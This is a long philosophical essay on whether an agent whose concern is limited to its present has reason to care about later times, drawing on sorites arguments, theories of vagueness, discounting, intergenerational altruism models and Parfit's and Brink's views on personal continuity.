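| The rest of my life | Yes | Yes, by including other people |
| Everyone's life at every time | Yes | No |

An agent in either of the middle rows has to defend its limit against both narrower and wider ones. Anyone can state the rules "only now" and "everything" without giving a length of time or a list of people. Thomas Nagel, whom Brink discusses, argued for the widest concern on the grounds that if I ignore my future, I fail to see the present as one time among others, and if I ignore other people, I fail to see myself as one person among others. But Parfit's objection to prudence showed that the same comparison between times and persons supports the narrowest concern equally well.

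An agent whose present lasts an hour cannot conclude that it should care about more merely because an hour is arbitrary, since it could equally well shrink its present to an instant. Caring only about an instant would make all options tie, so that rule would be useless, but it would not be arbitrary. The argument for wider concern needs the further premise that an agent's concern must be able to guide its choices. Most people will find that plausible, though an agent could deny it and accept that it has no reason to do anything. With this premise, the argument supports concern for everyone, not just for the agent's own future, unless the distinction between persons is as important as Sidgwick thought.

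Concern could instead fade gradually, for example if an agent halves the weight of an outcome for each hour of delay. Choosing an hour rather than sixty-one minutes is still arbitrary, but the choice matters much less than where a sharp boundary falls. With the longer period, a pain one hour away has a weight of about 0.506 instead of 0.5. Moving a sharp boundary from sixty minutes to sixty-one makes a pain due in between count in full instead of not at all. Gradual weights prevent a small difference in timing from having such a large effect, but they give some weight to every future hour, which an agent with present-only concern does not do.

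### Arbitrary boundaries and vague ones

A boundary is arbitrary if there is no reason to put it where it is rather than somewhere nearby, and vague if it has borderline cases. Either can occur without the other. If an agent's present ends exactly 3,600 seconds after each choice, its boundary is arbitrary, because there is no reason to prefer 3,600 seconds to 3,601, but it is not vague, because we can tell which side any pain falls on.

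Suppose a patient cares about getting through a fever and about nothing after it. The boundary is vague, because her temperature will fall through a range in which she is neither clearly feverish nor clearly well. But given what she cares about, placing the boundary somewhere in that range is not arbitrary. A boundary two days earlier would leave out some of the fever, and one two days later would include days when she was well. She could remove the vagueness by deciding that the fever ends when the thermometer first shows 37.5 degrees, but she would have no reason to choose 37.5 over 37.4.

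## Whether a vague boundary widens concern

For the patient who cares about nothing after her fever, the boundary of concern has borderline cases, as do the boundaries of most candidates for the present. This may seem to imply that an agent with such a boundary can't really stop caring there. The argument is that if no particular moment is the last that counts, the moment after any that counts must count too, so the agent's concern should spread further and further into the future.

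### One argument in two directions

This reasoning has the same form as the paradox of the heap, and philosophers call it a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap. In *Sorites on What Matters*, Pummer divides such arguments into an initiation premise, about the first item in a series, and a tolerance premise, which leads from each item to the next. Applied to concern, the argument runs:

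1. A pain that begins now counts.
2. If a pain that begins after some delay counts, so does the same pain one millisecond later.
3. So a pain that begins in a day counts.

A day contains 86.4 million milliseconds, so we reach the conclusion by applying the second premise 86.4 million times. We could reach a pain a hundred years away in about 3.2 trillion steps.

But the agent can also argue backward from the distant future. Under present-only concern, a pain in a hundred years doesn't count. The same pain one millisecond sooner can't count either, because if it did, the second premise would make the later one count. Repeating this step 3.2 trillion times leads to the conclusion that a pain that begins now doesn't count. The backward argument needs no new tolerance premise, because each step uses only the contrapositive of the second premise.

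If the tolerance premise is true, an agent cannot count a pain now and ignore a pain in a hundred years. But the premise gives the agent no reason to count both rather than neither.

The agent has to reject the tolerance premise, because the description of what it cares about includes both starting points: that a pain matters while it is happening, and that a pain next century does not. People respond to the paradox of the heap in the same way. Hardly anyone concludes from it that one grain of sand is a heap, or that ten billion grains are not. A person with no settled view about how far concern should reach could fairly reply that we are surer of the first starting point than of the second, but that person already doubts present-only concern and doesn't need the argument.

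### Whether a millisecond can matter so much

Rejecting the premise may be harder for concern than for heaps. Parfit's Combined Spectrum, a series of imaginary operations, helps to explain why. In Pummer's retelling, Derek walks into an operating room and somebody walks out a minute later. Before then, a scientist can flip any number of a hundred switches, each of which slightly weakens the psychological and physical relations between Derek and the person who comes out. That person is still Derek if she flips one switch, but is someone else, called Greta, if she flips all hundred.

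Parfit thought that if the scientist flips some middle number of switches, the question whether Derek survives has no yes-or-no answer. According to Pomona College's *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), he wanted to establish that "yes", "no" and even "yes and no" can be equally appropriate. He did not find this deeply puzzling, because once we know how many switches were flipped, we know everything that happened, and "Derek survived" and "Derek did not survive" are two descriptions of it. We could draw a line at fifty switches, but Parfit warned that "since our choice was arbitrary, it cannot justify any claim about what matters".

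Whether a pain two seconds away is in the present seems to be the same sort of question. Once we know the delay, we can call the pain present or not, as we please. But an agent who cares only about the present uses that description to decide whether to do anything about the pain, and that decision does not look like a choice between two descriptions of one outcome.

Pummer draws a similar contrast between heaps and values. When it is unclear whether some sand is a heap, "heap" and "not a heap" are two descriptions of the same facts. But whether one outcome is better than another is a difference in the facts themselves, even if nothing settles whether it is better. Pummer therefore finds cut-offs in value much more puzzling, and uses *hypersensitivity* for cases where a slight difference of one sort makes a radical difference of another, as when one more mild obscenity makes someone deserve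 hell instead of heaven.

If the agent's present lasts exactly one hour, its concern is hypersensitive to the millisecond at which the hour ends, because the two pains in the sorites argument differ only in their timing. Concern is not hypersensitive when it responds to a slight difference that causes larger ones. For example, a traveller who arrives a millisecond too late may miss a train and lose a job.

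Saying that the boundary is vague doesn't remove it. Pummer imagines a hundred possible worlds with exactly the same natural properties, ninety-nine of them very good and one not good at all. It would be incredible for one of these worlds to differ in value, and no less incredible if nothing determined which one. Similarly, the claim that a single millisecond determines whether a pain matters is hardly more believable if there is no fact about which millisecond it is.

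The agent has one reply, which draws on a note by Pummer. Suppose I want at least a hundred grains of sand. One grain then makes a large difference to whether I get what I want, but this isn't puzzling, because I don't want ninety-nine grains and do want a hundred. The agent could say that its own concern creates the cut-off at one hour in the same way. That explains how a millisecond can decide whether the agent gets what it cares about, but it doesn't address the separate charge that it would be arbitrary to care in this way.

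Even if hypersensitivity is as bad as Pummer thinks, avoiding it doesn't require the tolerance premise, because many slight differences can still add up to a large one. Suppose a pain counts in full up to a delay of one second, and each further millisecond reduces its weight by 1/2000 of the full amount. No single millisecond matters much, but a pain three seconds away doesn't count at all. An agent who accepts that trivial differences can't matter greatly therefore has a reason to let its concern fade gradually, but no reason to care about tomorrow.

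### A sharp boundary that nobody knows

The main theories of vagueness reject the tolerance premise in different ways, and they lead the agent to different choices. Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot discover. On their view, there is a smallest number of grains that makes a heap, and the tolerance premise is false at that point. The agent's present likewise has an exact length *D*, which the agent doesn't know.

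An agent that treats this like any other uncertainty will weigh an outcome by the probability that it falls within the present. An outcome at delay *x* then has weight

*w*(*x*) = *P*(*D* ≥ *x*).

If *D* is equally likely to lie anywhere between one second and three, the weight is 1 up to one second, then falls in a straight line to 0 at three. If *D* has an exponential distribution with a mean of two seconds, the weight is exp(−*x*/2), which never reaches zero. Harris and Laibson's agent, whose present ended at random, had weights of this kind. In the last column of the table, the present lasts at least one second, and the probability that it lasts at least *x* seconds is 1/*x*.

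| Delay | *D* uniform between one and three seconds | *D* exponential with mean two seconds | *P*(*D* ≥ *x*) = 1/*x* after one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two seconds | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| Four seconds | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| One minute | 0 | 9 in 10¹⁴ | 1 in 60 |
| One day | 0 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 86,400 |

With the exponential distribution, a pleasure of 10¹⁴ units a minute away would be worth about nine units now, so the agent would give up eight to get it. With the uniform distribution, no pleasure four seconds away is worth anything, however large. Both agents are unsure where their present ends, so this uncertainty alone does not give an agent a reason to consider the next minute. The agent must also regard a present that long as possible.

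There is also a limit on how much concern this kind of uncertainty can add. The area under the weight curve is always the expected length of the present:

∫₀^∞ *P*(*D* ≥ *x*) d*x* = *E*(*D*).

For the uniform and exponential distributions this area is two seconds, the same as for an agent certain that its present lasts two seconds. In the uniform case, moments after two seconds gain a total weight of a quarter of a second, and moments between one and two seconds lose the same amount. Uncertainty therefore shifts concern from nearer moments to later ones. Total concern grows only if the expected length of the present does, as in the third case, where both are infinite.

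### Whether vagueness is a kind of uncertainty

It is not obvious that the agent should treat its vague boundary in this way. Suppose it knows that a pain will begin in exactly two seconds, how bad the pain will be, and how long it will last. The only thing it doesn't know is whether two seconds from now still counts as "the present", and it would be strange for the agent to hope that the answer is no.

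Spencer (2022), in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*, discusses when such hopes make sense. Andrew Bacon holds that it is never rational to care about a vague matter for its own sake. Once you know all the precise facts, you may still be uncertain about the vague ones, but you should stop caring about them. Spencer thinks this is right about some things, including pain, if there are vague propositions. If you know exactly how painful a sensation is, and it falls near the borderline for being a pain, then hoping that it isn't a pain would mean having a preference about where the threshold for pain lies, which is bizarre.

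But Spencer thinks Bacon is wrong about permissibility. Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter in a park. He is permitted to look away for one second but not for five minutes, and thirty-one seconds is a borderline case. Even if he knows exactly how long he looked away and how negligent it was, he might still hope that what he did was permissible. That hope isn't bizarre, and we would think less of a father who didn't care whether he had done something impermissible.

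"Within my present" seems to resemble Spencer's treatment of pain more than Darryl's worry. The phrase is a rough label for short delays, and someone who knows the exact delay has nothing further to hope for. If so, the agent should forget about the label and decide how much it cares about a pain two seconds away. It may end up with the same weights as in the table, but they will reflect how much it cares rather than how unsure it is. But the agent may believe that some fact determines which pains give it reasons, just as Darryl believes that there is a fact about what he may do. Then its hope and its weighing by probability both make sense, but to defend that belief it would have to explain what sort of fact this is.

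### A boundary that nothing settles

On another family of theories, our use of a vague word leaves several boundaries open, and no hidden fact makes one of them correct. A *sharpening* is one permissible way of drawing the line. A statement is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise indeterminate.

Suppose the sharpenings put the end of the agent's present at each millisecond between one second and three. That range contains about 2,000 steps, and on each sharpening exactly one of them leads from a pain that counts to a pain that doesn't. The tolerance premise, which covers all the steps, is therefore false on every sharpening. But any single step makes this difference on only about one sharpening in 2,000, which would explain why each step looks harmless.

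What should an agent do about an outcome in the zone? Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, begins with a case from Peter van Inwagen. Alpha is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet, and a person called Omega will come out. It is indeterminate whether Alpha is Omega. Alpha cares only about himself, and a broker offers to make Omega rich if Alpha gives up the money for a last party. Williams assigns these values to the results:

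| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If Alpha merely didn't know whether he would survive, and the odds were even, the expected value would be 0 for investing and −40 for rejecting, so he should invest. But if nothing settles whether he is Omega, Williams denies that Alpha can average the two columns in this way.

Williams objects to the suggestion that Alpha should play safe and always treat Omega as himself. Williams argues that if what happens to Omega always matters to Alpha's self-interested choices, and survival is what matters to self-interest, then Omega *is* Alpha, and the case was not indeterminate after all. By the same reasoning, always ignoring Omega would turn indeterminate survival into death. The objection also applies to the present. If an agent with a vague present of one to three seconds always counted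 outcomes in the blurred zone, its present would last three seconds and would not be vague.

Williams considers a rule called Caprice, under which an agent may do anything that is best on at least one sharpening. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which the agent should choose at random, giving each option a probability equal to the share of sharpenings on which it is best. If Alpha is Omega on half the sharpenings, Alpha invests with probability one half. Larger riches would not make him more likely to invest.

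Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of pleasure now for 10 units in two seconds. About half the sharpenings count the later pleasure, so it accepts about half the time, and it would still accept only half the time for ten million units. If the pleasure comes in four seconds, it never accepts, because no sharpening counts it. Randomize therefore gives the present a blurred edge but no tail. (If there were sharpenings of every length, there would be a tiny chance of accepting at any delay, but raising the stakes would not increase it.)

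The rule also doesn't allow compromises. Williams's example is a patient on the borderline between life and death. Expensive treatment is best if the patient is alive and no treatment is best if the patient is dead, so a cheap, mediocre treatment is never best and the doctor may not choose it. Suppose our agent faces a pain of 10 units in two seconds. It can do nothing, prevent half the pain by accepting 2 units of pain now, or prevent all of it by accepting 6. If the later pain counts, these options are worth −10, −7 and −6. If it doesn't, they are worth 0, −2 and −6. Preventing half the pain is not best in either case, so the agent may not choose it. An agent that gave the later pain half weight would value the options at −5, −4.5 and −6, and would prevent half the pain.

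### Choosing more than once

Random choices can conflict with one another. Suppose it is indeterminate whether Thursday still belongs to the patient's fever. On Monday she gives up a treat worth 10 to get something worth 100 on Thursday. On Tuesday someone offers her a treat worth 5 if she cancels the Thursday reward. Each choice is best on some sharpening of the boundary, but if she makes both, she ends up with 5 when she could have had 10, which is worse wherever her fever ends.

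In Williams's solution, each action rules out the sharpenings on which it was wrong. After giving up the treat on Monday, the patient counts Thursday as part of her fever, so she refuses to cancel. Her boundary becomes more precise as she makes choices. On the more ambitious version of the theory, she has really decided where it lies, though she had no grounds for the decision.

A vague boundary might seem to let concern spread, because an agent that has agreed to count one delay may feel bound to count the next. Williams describes such pressure in the "forced march", in which a questioner leads someone through a series of colours from red to orange and asks about each one. Suppose the questioner asks instead about ninety-nine borderline delays between one second and three, in increasing order, and the line is equally likely to fall in any of a hundred places. After ninety answers of "that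 counts", ten places remain, and nine of them would include the next delay, so the chance of another "that counts" is nine in ten. If the questioner had begun with that delay, the chance would have been nine in a hundred.

But when the questions go in decreasing order, the pressure towards "that doesn't count" is just as strong. Before the questions start, the agent is equally likely to end up drawing its line at any of the hundred places, whichever order the questioner uses. The march makes each next step hard to resist, but it doesn't move the boundary outwards on average. Williams admits that real people may behave differently. For example, they tend to go back and change their last few answers once they have switched.

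Hedden's way of judging agents rules out a scoreboard, because what an agent ought to think now cannot depend directly on what it thought before. The philosopher Sarah Moss, whom Podgorski counts as sympathetic to Hedden's project, defends a moment-by-moment theory of this kind for choices under indeterminacy. She compares the agent to someone torn between values that cannot be ranked. A woman who pays for a year of law school and then leaves to paint has wasted her money, but if she was torn between the two lives, neither decision was necessarily irrational when she made it. In *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, Williams makes a similar comparison in reverse, explaining choices between conflicting values as choices under indeterminacy.

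The moment-by-moment theory suits an agent with present-only concern fairly well. On Tuesday, the patient gives Monday's treat no weight because it is in the past. She has no reason to avoid a sequence of choices that is wasteful as a whole if the waste has already happened. But the theory does not extend her concern further than Randomize does. On both days, she can count only what some sharpening includes, and none includes the summer after her recovery.

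### Concern that fades by degrees

A third kind of theory allows statements to be true to a degree. It might be half true that a pain two seconds from now is in the present, and the agent could give that pain half its usual weight. If the degree falls evenly from 1 at one second to 0 at three, the weights in that range are (3 − *x*)/2, the same as for the uniform distribution. The agent then has a discount curve, like those that economists use to describe impatience. The sorites argument fails because each step is slightly less than fully true, and these small shortfalls add up.

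The table compares what an agent will accept in return for 1 unit of pleasure now. In the first two columns, the number in brackets is what the later pleasure is worth to the agent.

| Offer | Weight falls evenly from one second to three | Weight is exp(−*x*/2) | Randomize, with sharpenings from one second to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units in two seconds | Refuses (0.75) | Refuses (0.55) | Accepts half the time |
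| 10 units in two seconds | Accepts (5) | Accepts (3.7) | Accepts half the time |
| A million units in four seconds | Refuses (0) | Accepts (about 135,000) | Refuses |
| 10¹⁵ units in one minute | Refuses (0) | Accepts (about 94) | Refuses |

Agents with weights refuse small rewards in the blurred zone but accept large ones. Williams calls this pattern Threshold and argues that anyone who favours it must either treat vagueness as ignorance or accept degrees of truth.

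Degrees also affect what such an agent cares about. *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival* (Williams, 2014) recounts David Lewis's argument against Parfit that if personal identity can be indeterminate, caring about identity and caring about psychological connections may amount to the same thing. If Lewis is right, an agent could say either that it cares about what lies within its present or that it cares about outcomes in proportion to their nearness, and mean the same thing. But its concern would then fade gradually until a last moment instead of dropping suddenly, so it could no longer say that everything either counts in full or doesn't count, as the original formula for present-only concern required.

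### Whether the blur itself has an end

In these examples, the blurred zone begins at exactly one second and ends at exactly three. That precision looks suspicious, because if it is unclear where the present ends, it should also be unclear where the unclear cases end. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, and it might seem to restore the tail that the uniform distribution cut off.

A sharp end to the zone is less objectionable than a sharp end to the present. When the weight falls evenly, a pain at 2.999 seconds has a weight of 0.0005 and a pain at three seconds has none, so the last millisecond lowers the weight no more than any other in the zone. Still, three seconds is the shortest delay that no reward, however large, can make up for. Anyone who thinks a millisecond cannot decide whether an outcome counts *at all* will want to blur the zone's outer edge too.

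Suppose the agent does this by letting the zone run on for up to another half-second. The new zone also has an outer edge, which needs blurring in turn, and so on without end. It doesn't follow that the agent's concern has no end. If each new margin is half as long as the one before, the margins come to

½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 second,

and nothing more than four seconds away ever counts. If every margin is a full half-second, there is no limit, but it takes 172,794 rounds of blurring to reach the next day. The weights also shrink quickly. If the agent gives each further half-second only an even chance of belonging to the zone, provided that the ones before it do, the chance that the zone reaches a full minute is about 5 in 10³⁵.

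If it is unclear whether the zone begins at exactly one second, some pains slightly nearer than that may also count for less than full weight. An agent that accepted unlimited blurring both inwards and outwards would give a little weight to next year and slightly less than full weight to a pain starting now.

Another possible reason to insist on a tail is that nobody should be completely certain of anything, so there may be a minute chance that a day from now belongs to the present. But the same caution would leave a minute chance that a single grain of sand is a heap. A single grain is clearly not a heap, just as tomorrow afternoon is clearly outside a present of a few seconds. Doubts about such clear cases come from general caution, or from not knowing what a word means, rather than from vagueness.

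### What the agent would do about the button

It matters a good deal whether vagueness gives the agent a softer edge, a thin tail or equal concern for all times. In Parfit's case of the agony and the button, suppose that pressing the button spares the agent one more minute of agony but brings fifty years of it, starting in three minutes. With a softer edge that ends at three seconds, the minute counts as two weighted seconds and the fifty years count as nothing, so the agent presses. With the exponential tail, the agent gives the fifty years some weight but still presses, because they count as less than 2 × 10⁻³⁹ seconds.

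The third distribution has weights of 1/*x*, and its thicker tail makes a practical difference. The minute of agony comes to about 5 weighted seconds and the fifty years to about 16, so the agent doesn't press. It would press only if the agony stayed away for nearly four months. But to have those weights, the agent must think there is one chance in 86,400 that its present lasts at least a day, and one in about 32 million that it lasts at least a year. Someone who can't say whether a present of "a few seconds" ends after one second or three has no such doubts. An agent that does have them, perhaps because it can't decide between the span of experience and the whole of an action, is unsure which boundary to adopt. It can be unsure of this even if each boundary it is considering is perfectly sharp.

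None of the theories supports equal concern for all times. An agent uncertain about how long its present lasts could reach equal concern only if it were sure that its present outlasts every delay it might consider. The sorites argument could lead it there only if it accepted a premise that would equally let it care about nothing. The idea that trivial differences can't matter much supports letting concern fade gradually, but a fade over a few seconds is enough.

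If vagueness did widen concern, it would widen prudential concern too. Dying can be gradual, and it is indefinite whether someone who enters van Inwagen's Cabinet survives. By the argument from milliseconds, a prudent person who cares about the last moment of her life should care about the next one, and eventually about what happens to her remains. Few people would accept this as a reason to extend self-interest beyond death.

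Using shorter units does not remove the vagueness either. Hedden objects that psychological connections come in degrees, and Podgorski replies that the distinction between time-slices we can assess as rational and those we can't also has borderline cases. Someone falling asleep has no exact last moment of being an agent. If the present is the shortest stretch in which an agent can deliberate or act, its length will be unclear for the same reason. An instant has an exact end, but if the present is only an instant, all the agent's options tie.

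## Whether concern passes along overlapping stages

An agent's concern may seem to spread beyond its present even if that present ends at an exact instant. Suppose the present lasts exactly one hour from the moment each stage begins. The stage that begins at noon and the stage that begins at 12:30 then both care about the half-hour before one. The 12:30 stage shares the next half-hour with the stage that begins at one, and so on, so concern seems to pass from stage to stage through the whole life. It would reach noon the next day in 46 half-hour steps, none of which relies on a vague word.

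The argument needs both a moving boundary and an agent whose stages continue without a gap. If the present is a three-second span of experience, no span includes both the last thought before a dreamless sleep and the first thought after it, so the chain of overlapping stages would end when the sleep begins.

A more basic problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow. The noon stage cares about the half-hour before one, and the next stage cares about the half-hour after one, but this doesn't make the noon stage care about the half-hour after one. Two strangers who share a taxi for part of a journey may both want that part to go smoothly without caring what happens to each other afterward. The argument also needs the premise that a stage takes on some of the concerns of a later stage it overlaps with. In Brink's comparison of a person to a rope, overlap only puts the strands side by side, and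 this premise would add the friction that lets a pull on one strand move the rest.

### What one generation wants for the next

Economists have studied a similar chain in families. In *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, Barro (1974) considered whether people feel richer when their government borrows money that later taxpayers must repay. He showed that expecting to die before the taxes arrive does not make people feel richer, so long as a "chain of operative intergenerational transfers" connects them to later generations.

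Groth (2016), in *Bequests and the modified golden rule*, sets out the reasoning behind this. Leaving out details such as the number of children, the total welfare of generation *t* is

*U*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *aU*(*t* + 1),

where *u*(*t*) is what the generation gets from its own consumption and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. The next generation's welfare has the same form, so we can substitute it into the formula, and then do the same for the generation after that:

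*U*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *au*(*t* + 1) + *a*²*u*(*t* + 2) + *a*³*u*(*t* + 3) + …

Each generation cares directly only about the next one, but it acts as if it cared about all of them. If each generation gives the next a weight of *a* = 0.5, the tenth generation after it has a weight of 1/1,024, and no generation has a weight of zero.

This works because parents value their children's *total* welfare, which includes the children's concern for their own children. Ray (1987), in *Nonpaternalistic intergenerational altruism*, studied families of this kind, and Galperti and Strulovici (2017), in *A Theory of Intergenerational Altruism*, call such concern "pure" altruism. They contrast it with "paternalistic" altruism, which values only what later generations get from their own consumption. If that concern extends only to the next generation, the formula is

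*U*(*t*) = *u*(*t*) + *au*(*t* + 1),

and there is nothing further to substitute. A father of this sort wants his daughter to eat well, but her worries about her own children don't count for him, and his concern ends with her.

### Three ways to value the next stage

The same distinction applies to the stages of one agent, except that consecutive stages overlap. If the noon stage added all of the next stage's welfare to its own, it would count the half-hour before one twice. Suppose instead that it counts its own hour in full and gives a weight of 0.5 to what the next stage adds after one o'clock. If it values only the next stage's experience, this addition is the half-hour from one to half past. If it values the next stage's welfare, and every later stage has the same kind of concern, the addition also includes everything later that the next stage values.

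| Half-hour beginning at | Values only its own hour | Also values the next stage's experience | Also values the next stage's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12:30 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1:00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1:30 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5:30 | 0 | 0 | About 0.001 |

An agent with present-only concern has the weights in the "own hour" column. It values a pleasure at a quarter to one because the pleasure falls within its own hour, and whether the pleasure also falls within a later stage's hour makes no difference. The overlap adds nothing to what the agent cares about, though it can make the agent look more concerned about the future than it is, as when the agent with 100 units still had 37 after an hour.

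The series of weights in the last column is endless, but the weights after one o'clock add up to the equivalent of only half an hour. Parfit's button spares the agent one minute of agony now and brings fifty years of it later. An agent that values the next stage's welfare in this way won't press the button if the agony returns after an hour, because the fifty years then count as thirty minutes. If it returns after three and a half hours, the fifty years count as less than one minute, and the agent presses.

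The series also requires every later stage to have the same kind of concern. Suppose that the noon stage values the next stage's welfare, but all the later stages have present-only concern. The next stage's welfare then consists only of what happens in its own hour, so the noon stage's concern extends only to half past one. Millner (2016), in *Heterogeneous intergenerational altruism*, makes a related criticism of the economic models, which assume that all generations are altruistic in the same way. In effect, people in these models impose their own preferences on their descendants, whether or not the descendants share them. Galperti and Strulovici defend the assumption partly by arguing that nobody knows what distant generations will want, so one's own preferences may be the best guess. That defense doesn't apply to an agent that knows it will have present-only concern all afternoon.

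### Caring about several successors at once

The half-hour step was arbitrary. With ten-minute steps, the noon stage overlaps five later stages. If overlap gave it a reason to value a later stage's welfare, it would presumably have a reason to value all five directly. Galperti and Strulovici show that valuing more than just the next stage directly changes the pattern of concern.

Suppose a grandmother gives a weight of 0.25 to her son's total welfare and 0.125 to her granddaughter's, halving the weight for each further generation, and everyone in the family weights their own descendants the same way. Her son's consumption then has a weight of 0.25 for her. Her granddaughter's has a weight of 0.1875, of which 0.125 is direct and the rest arises because her son's welfare depends partly on his daughter's. She therefore gives her granddaughter's consumption three-quarters of the weight she gives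 her son's, but the son gives his daughter's consumption only a quarter of the weight he gives his own. As a result, the grandmother wants him to leave his daughter more than he wants to.

These are the weights of quasi-hyperbolic discounting, with *β* = 1/3 and *δ* = 0.75. A special weight on the present can therefore come from caring directly about several later generations, as well as from caring too little about them. Ray describes families whose disagreements of this kind lead to an equilibrium where everyone could have consumed more at every date. This can happen only if people care about descendants beyond their immediate successors.

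If an agent's stages were related in this way, its concern would spread along its life, but it would not become prudent in Sidgwick's sense. At noon it would want its 12:10 self to save more for 12:20 than that self will want to save.

### Connectedness and continuity

Perhaps concern should pass along the chain because of how the stages are linked, regardless of what each stage values. Parfit distinguished two relations that might provide this link. *Connectedness* is the holding of direct psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, and *continuity* is the holding of a chain of them. If I can't remember a certain day last year, I have no direct memory connection to it. But there is still continuity of memory if, on every day since, I remembered the day before.

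Connectedness can fade over time without breaking continuity. After twenty years, few direct connections may remain, but continuity holds if each day is closely connected to the next.

Sharing time with a later stage is like connectedness in this respect. The noon stage shares half an hour with the stage that begins at 12:30, one minute with the one that begins at 12:59, and no time with the one that begins at 1:15. The overlap argument works only if concern depends on a relation like continuity, such as being linked by a chain of overlapping stages. Present-only concern depends on falling within the same present, which is not that kind of relation.

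We don't usually think a reason for concern passes along every chain. Parfit compares continuity to being "related to" someone and connectedness to being "closely related". Many people think they have special duties to close relatives, weaker duties to more distant relatives and none to very distant ones. A chain of close relatives may link me to a tenth cousin, but I don't owe the cousin what I owe my sister.

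Brink thinks continuity is the right relation for a single person. If A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Continuity carries over in this way but connectedness doesn't, so Brink argues that a psychological account of personal identity should use continuity. Weaker connections to one's distant future would then be no reason to care less about it.

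If Brink is right, the agent has a reason to care about its whole life, but that reason does not come from the overlap between its presents. The links in Brink's chain are memories, intentions and other psychological relations, which would be the same whether the agent's present lasted a second or a day. A chain of overlapping presents also reaches equally far however long each present lasts, so an agent that cared about everything on the chain would no longer need *d* to determine what it cares about.

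It is also doubtful that a psychological chain can justify concern. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Gustafsson discusses Parfit's case of a sleeping pill that lets you stay awake for an hour but erases your memory of the second half of that hour. If you took the pill nearly an hour ago, and only memories count as connections, no chain leads from you now to the person who will wake up in your bed. If concern required such a chain, learning that you had taken this pill should be as bad as learning that you had taken a fatal poison, which is hard to believe.

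One could let the chain run back to before the pill and then forward to the morning, but such chains also link people who should not be linked. If surgeons divide your brain and transplant each half into a different body, a chain runs from one of the resulting people back to you and forward to the other. Yet neither seems to have a reason to care about the other as he does about himself. Gustafsson concludes that psychological continuity can't be enough and that the brain must also persist. A brain persists through the forgotten half-hour, as does a series of overlapping hours, but the brain would persist even if the agent's presents didn't overlap.

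### Melodies and unfinished acts

The best defence of the missing premise appeals to goods that extend beyond the present. Perhaps a stage can't value its share of such a good without also valuing the good's completion by a later stage. Brink observes that many goods in life, especially the achievement of worthwhile projects, seem to require someone who lasts for some time.

Suppose the agent at noon knows that a four-minute song will come on the radio at two minutes to one. The first two minutes are worth 4 units if the song finishes and 1 unit if the radio goes off at one o'clock. The agent therefore has a reason to keep the radio on until two minutes past one, and it should accept up to 3 units of discomfort to do so. But it values the ending only for what it adds to the opening. The pleasure of hearing the last two minutes has no value to the agent, so it doesn't care how well the singer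 performs them, provided the song finishes. It also doesn't care what comes on next.

A hedonist will doubt even this. If the radio goes off at one, the agent has heard and felt exactly what they would have by then if the song had continued. The disappointment comes later, so it is hard to see how the opening could have been less pleasant.

The defence works better for acts. Suppose writing a letter of apology takes from noon until half past one. At one o'clock, the unfinished letter may have little value unless the agent completes it, whether or not writing it was pleasant. Someone who values it as part of an apology has a reason to care about the next half-hour, and perhaps about whether the letter arrives.

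On this view, how far an agent's concern extends depends on the goods it has under way when its present ends. It extends a few minutes for a song, and half an hour or a few days for a letter of apology. Concern doesn't pass from one good to the next just because they overlap. If the agent starts cooking before it finishes the letter, a burnt dinner doesn't make the apology worth less. Concern would pass along only if the value of one good depended on the completion of the next, as the value of a sentence may depend on the chapter and the value of the chapter on the book. An agent writing such a sentence might care about the two years it will take to finish the book. It would care because the sentence is part of the book, whether or not the hours in between overlap.

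The longest such good would be a whole life. Brink describes the view that a life in which misfortune comes before success is better than one with the same goods and evils in the opposite order. He considers this view coherent but does not defend it. If it is right, what happens in forty years may affect how good it is for a life to contain a bad hour now. But an agent that cares only about the hour can ignore this effect, because it concerns the value of the life. To extend the agent's concern to the whole life, the defence needs the stronger claim that later events make *the hour itself* better or worse.

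An agent that accepts such a claim, or that cares whether its letter will be finished, no longer has present-only concern. Like the duellist who cares about performing an act that will become a killing, it cares about something that happens after its present ends. An agent with present-only concern must judge the value of the half-written letter as it stands at one o'clock, so at noon it has no reason to start unless the first hour of writing is worth something on its own.
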